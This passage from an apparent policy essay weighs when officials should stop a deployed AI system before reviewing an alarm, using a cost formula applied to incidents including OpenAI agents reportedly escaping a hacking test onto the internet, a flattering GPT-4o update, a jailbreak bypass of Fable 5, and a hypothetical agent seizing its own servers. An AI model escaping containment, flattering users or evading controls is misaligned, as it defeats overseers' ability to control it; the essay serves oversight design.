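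A two-stage rule would work better. The developer could send a warning of a few lines within 24 hours of any unexplained escape from a test or loss of control, even if nobody was hurt, and a full report within 15 days. Most of the warnings would turn out to be trivial, so the reviewers would need enough staff to read them.

Reviewers could also work inside the companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that the law require embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with much the same access as employees, and reports that Anthropic has begun working with some. An embedded evaluator could start checking an alarm within minutes instead of waiting for the company to send its records. The evaluator might still have misread the hacking test on 27 June, as OpenAI's own staff did, but would have had no release schedule to protect. This arrangement would speed up a stop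 only if the evaluator were allowed to call the government without first asking the company.

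## When to act before review: a calculation applied to the cases

Even with faster incident reports and evaluators inside the companies, somebody has to decide whether a system keeps running during the review. A simple calculation can help. The rule below is an original illustration. No court or regulator uses it in this form, and most of its numbers are assumptions.

### A rule for stopping first

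Suppose an official receives an alarm about a deployed AI system. The official can stop the system at once and review the evidence afterwards, or review the evidence first and stop the system only if the alarm proves correct. The better choice depends on five quantities:

- p is the chance that the danger is real.
- h is the net harm per hour if it is real, meaning the harm the running system does minus the harm of switching it off.
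- c is the hourly cost of a needless stop.
- T is the number of hours an accurate review takes.
- R is the number of hours until somebody lifts a needless stop.

If the danger is real, reviewing first lets it continue for T hours, which costs hT. If it isn't real, stopping first costs cR. Weighting each cost by its probability, stopping first is better when p × hT is greater than (1 − p) × cR. Rearranged, this becomes:

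**p/(1 − p) > (c/h) × (R/T)**

The left side is the odds that the danger is real. Suppose a needless stop does a tenth as much harm per hour as a real danger, so c/h is 0.1. If officials lift a needless stop as soon as the review ends, R equals T and the odds must be better than 1 to 10, so p must be above about 9 percent. An official who always acted at that threshold would order ten needless stops for every justified one, and the harm they did would equal the harm the justified stop prevented.

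Now suppose the review takes 72 hours but a needless stop lasts 18 days, slightly shorter than the Fable 5 shutdown. R is then six times T, so the odds must exceed 0.6 and the threshold for p rises to 37.5 percent. The danger is the same as before, but officials need about four times as much confidence because a mistaken stop takes longer to undo.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) reasonably argues that the seriousness of the consequences helps determine how strong the evidence must be. In an emergency, though, acting and waiting for review can both have serious consequences. A large h is a reason to act on weaker evidence, and a large c is a reason to demand stronger evidence.

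American judges face a similar problem when someone asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until a trial. In *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, the appeals judge Richard Posner (1986) wrote that a judge should grant the injunction only if P × Hp is greater than (1 − P) × Hd. P is the chance that the plaintiff will win at trial, Hp is the harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the injunction, and Hd is the harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. The formula can include harm to third parties on either side, whereas Anthropic's draft bill would require a judge to weigh only the harm from a stop.

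Posner also warned that judges usually cannot put numbers on these factors. *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure*, a critique of his formula, found that trial judges were unsure how to use it. Officials would have the same trouble with c and h, so the rule is better for identifying which facts matter than for reaching a decision.

Officials could sometimes estimate p from past alerts. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends that organisations record their false alarms and set a tolerance for both false alarms and missed dangers. If 30 of the last 200 alerts of a given type were real, 15 percent is a sensible starting estimate of p for the next one. Orders against a whole model are too rare for this method.

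### Why quick restoration matters

Trying Amazon's examples on other models would have taken about a day, so T is 24 hours. With R at 18 days and c/h still at 0.1, officials should have stopped Fable 5 before review only if they were at least 64 percent sure of the danger. If they could have lifted a mistaken order within a day, the threshold would have been 9 percent.

Stopping a system an hour sooner can still be worth more than restoring it an hour sooner. If p is 30 percent and h is ten times c, stopping an hour sooner saves 3c on average, while ending a needless stop an hour sooner saves 0.7c. But restoration usually offers far more hours to save. Anthropic took nearly five hours to carry out the June order, so an instant switch would have saved at most 15c. Halving an 18-day restoration would have saved about 151c, roughly ten times as much.

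R can rarely be shorter than T, because officials will not normally lift an order before they have checked the alarm. A faster review shortens T, and it can also shorten R if somebody has the authority to lift the order the same day. If the review gets faster but restoration doesn't, the case for stopping first becomes weaker.

Existing laws barely cover when a stopped system may resume. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found that none covers it completely. He contrasts them with aviation, where regulators grounded the 737 MAX with no end date and it returned after they had specified the repairs each plane needed. Regulators also set no end date when they grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013 after two battery incidents. It could fly again once its operators had modified the battery system.

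Requiring proof of a repair works well when the danger is real, but after a false alarm there is nothing to repair. An AI law should let a company end an order either by fixing the danger or by showing that there was none.

### One large, irreversible loss

Some dangers do their harm all at once. A model that helps an attacker break into an electricity network may do nothing visible for days and then cause a disaster. Let L be the loss from the disaster. If the disaster has a constant chance of striking, at a rate of λ per hour, the probability that it happens during a review of T hours is 1 − e^(−λT), where e is about 2.718. The expected harm from waiting is L(1 − e^(−λT)), which replaces hT in the rule.

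Suppose L is $10 billion, λ is 1 percent per hour, a needless stop costs $1 million an hour, and officials take 18 days to lift it. The stop then costs $432 million in total.

| Length of review | Chance of the loss during the review, if the danger is real | Expected loss from waiting, if the danger is real | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 51% | $5.1 billion | About 8% |
| 4 hours | 3.9% | $392 million | About 52% |

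The loss is equally severe in both rows. With a 72-hour review, even a modest suspicion justifies stopping the system first, because any disaster would probably happen before the reviewers finish. With a four-hour review, waiting is usually better, because little can go wrong in that time and a mistaken order would last 18 days. If officials could also lift a mistaken order after four hours, the threshold for stopping first would fall from 52 percent to 1 percent.

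Economists who study climate change have found the same pattern. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains that waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but that acting early is better when people learn slowly and a tipping point may arrive soon. It also warns against turning this reasoning into one numerical multiplier for all cases.

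That warning applies even more strongly to AI, because the answer depends heavily on λ, whose value nobody knows. The FAA engineer's estimate of a 25 percent chance of another 737 MAX accident within 60 days implies a λ of about 0.02 percent per hour. Using that figure in the example above, with a 72-hour review, raises the threshold from 8 percent to 75 percent. An official who says that a disaster could happen at any moment should therefore have to estimate how likely it is in the next few days.

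The scale that Anthropic is drafting with other companies could help officials make that estimate. It would score each jailbreak on four criteria. Two of them, how much capability the user gains and how many kinds of attack the jailbreak helps with, concern the size of the harm. The other two, how easily someone can turn the jailbreak into an attack and how easily people can find it, affect how soon the harm arrives. A jailbreak that unlocks only what weaker models can already do would score low for capability gain. If that was true of Amazon's bypass, h was close to zero and no value of p would have justified the order.

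### Orders given in bad faith

So far p has been an honest estimate. Suppose instead that 40 percent of emergency orders are pretexts with no real danger behind them, and that outsiders can't tell which ones. If an official claims a 50 percent chance of danger, that estimate holds only for the 60 percent of orders that are honest, so the chance that the danger is real is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 percent.

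This correction changes the decision in the earlier example. With a 72-hour review and an 18-day restoration, the threshold was 37.5 percent, so a stated 50 percent would justify stopping first but the corrected 30 percent would not. If the law ended every unconfirmed order after 12 days, the threshold would fall to about 29 percent, and the corrected 30 percent would justify stopping first.

The 40 percent figure is invented, and the right one will differ between orders. It should be low when anybody can check the evidence, as with Grok's images, and higher when outsiders can't, as with the Pentagon's claim about Anthropic. Officials who keep their evidence secret should expect people to suspect a pretext more often, which is a good reason to show the evidence to an independent reviewer.

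### Where the time went in each case

The table gives the four times for the main incidents. Where a stop was justified, restoration time is how long the system or product stayed out of use.

| Incident | Detection | Decision | Execution | Restoration | Main source of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | About 2 days | About 1 day | Under 5 hours | 14 days for approved Mythos 5 users, nearly 19 days for Fable 5 | Restoration: Anthropic had to negotiate what would be enough |
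| OpenAI's hacking tests, July 2026 | 11.5 days from the agents' renewed internet access | 5.5 hours | About a day for the test, 10 days for the last related model | Test still disabled when OpenAI reported in August | Detection, after staff let an earlier run continue |
| Flattering GPT-4o update, 2025 | Up to 3 days | Hours | A day or two | Not needed: users got the old version back | Detection: OpenAI trusted ratings over its testers |
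| Grok, X's own ban on editing, 2026 | About 2 days | About 12 days, including execution | Still incomplete a week later | Ban not lifted | Decision: X left the feature on |
| Grok, Malaysia's block, 2026 | About 3 days | 8 days | No published time | 12 days | Decision: the regulator waited for X |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Minutes after the opening | About 45 minutes, including execution | Included in the decision time | Not applicable | Decision: staff looked for the fault before disconnecting |
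| Market-wide halts, March 2020 | About 1 second | None on the day | Automatic for shares, about a minute at CME | 15 minutes, then up to 15 more to resume | Execution by hand at CME |
| Boeing 737 MAX in the US, 2019 | Immediate after each crash | 135 days after the first crash, 85 hours after the second | Immediate, except for planes in the air | 20 months | Decision: the FAA waited for data |
| Tomato warning, 2008 | Start of the outbreak unclear | 16 days from New Mexico's report | Public advice, with no order to carry out | 40 days | Restoration: officials kept the warning without finding a source |

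Execution was the main problem only in March 2020, when it took about a minute. A faster switch would have helped a little with Fable 5, but would not have helped the FAA decide or OpenAI learn that its agents were on the internet.

The rule gives a clear answer for Knight, which was losing more than $10 million a minute. Even if disconnecting the router had cost $5 million an hour, a suspicion of less than 1 percent would have justified it, provided Knight could reconnect as soon as it had checked. The Grok case is easier still, because p was close to 100 percent and the only serious question was which feature to switch off. For OpenAI's alert on 19 July, c was only a few hours of delayed research, so it is hard to think of a plausible estimate that favors waiting.

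None of the companies in the table kept a needless stop in place for too long. This is expected, since a company loses money every hour its product is off. Officials don't lose that money, but they will get the blame if they lift an order and something terrible happens. But the sample is small and consists mostly of famous failures, so it can't show how often either kind of mistake happens.

### What the formula leaves out

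T is the length of an accurate review, but reviewers are sometimes wrong. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes the alert of 27 June, after which on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. If they had paused the test first, they would probably have reached the same conclusion and restarted it a few hours later. Stopping first prevents harm only while the review lasts, and it can't correct a bad review. It may also create a bias, because officials who have already shut a model down will want to find that they were right. A developer that reviews a request before acting has the opposite bias.

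The formula also allows only a full stop or none, which makes the choice look harder than it often is. In the example with the 37.5 percent threshold, suppose disabling one feature would prevent 80 percent of the net harm and cause 10 percent of the losses of a full stop. Disabling the feature before the review is then worthwhile if p is above 7 percent, while stopping the whole system instead is worthwhile only if p is above 73 percent. Between those values, disabling the feature is better than either a full stop or doing nothing. These figures depend on finding a feature that causes most of the harm, as photo editing did in Grok. There may be no such feature when an agent has taken control of its own servers.

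Some costs continue after the order ends. Perez describes the six-month ban on deepwater drilling that the US government imposed after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster. A court blocked the ban, but rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, drilling permits fell sharply, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. An AI developer could similarly lose customers who no longer trust its models to stay online. If a needless stop in the $10 billion example also did $500 million of permanent damage, the threshold for a 72-hour review would roughly double, from 8 to 15 percent. Restoring service quickly can't undo that damage, though it might make customers less likely to leave. The formula also omits the trust that a late stop can destroy.

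A stop can also be dangerous in itself. In another of Perez's cases, firefighters in Quebec in 2013 put out a fire on a parked oil train and shut down its locomotive, as railway instructions directed. The shutdown cut off the air supply to the brakes. The train later rolled downhill into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where fire and explosions killed 47 people. An agent that loses power halfway through changing a hospital's records could leave them worse than if it had finished. Officials should include such harm when they estimate h, but in an emergency they may not know about it.

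The calculation's most difficult omission is that officials choose when to claim an emergency. If the law sets a threshold of 37.5 percent, an official who wants to act will be tempted to claim 40 percent. A fast channel may also increase the share of emergency claims that are pretexts, because it makes pretexts easier to carry out.

Railways have long had this problem with passenger alarms. One British operator counted 219 malicious activations in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, and British law makes it an offence to use an alarm without reasonable cause. Fining officials for honest mistakes would make them hesitate when a danger was real, so it might be better to make the government pay for needless stops. In Posner's case, the company that obtained the injunction had to post a $5 million bond to cover the other side's losses if the injunction proved wrong. An agency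 that had to compensate a developer would have a reason to check its evidence and lift the order quickly.

Compensation paid months later may not save a small company, and it does nothing for a patient whose hospital lost a model it relied on. Lichtman (2007), in *Irreparable Benefits*, explains that courts deciding on preliminary relief try to minimise irreversible mistakes. Officials could do the same by giving less weight to losses that the state can repay, but they would still need to count the harm to users in full.

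An agency could also publish the probability it assigned to each alarm and, once the facts were known, whether the danger was real. If most of the alarms it rated at 50 percent turned out false, judges would know to discount the next one. This would work for frequent, narrow orders, such as suspending accounts, but for orders against whole models it could take decades to collect enough cases to tell whether an agency was dishonest or just unlucky.
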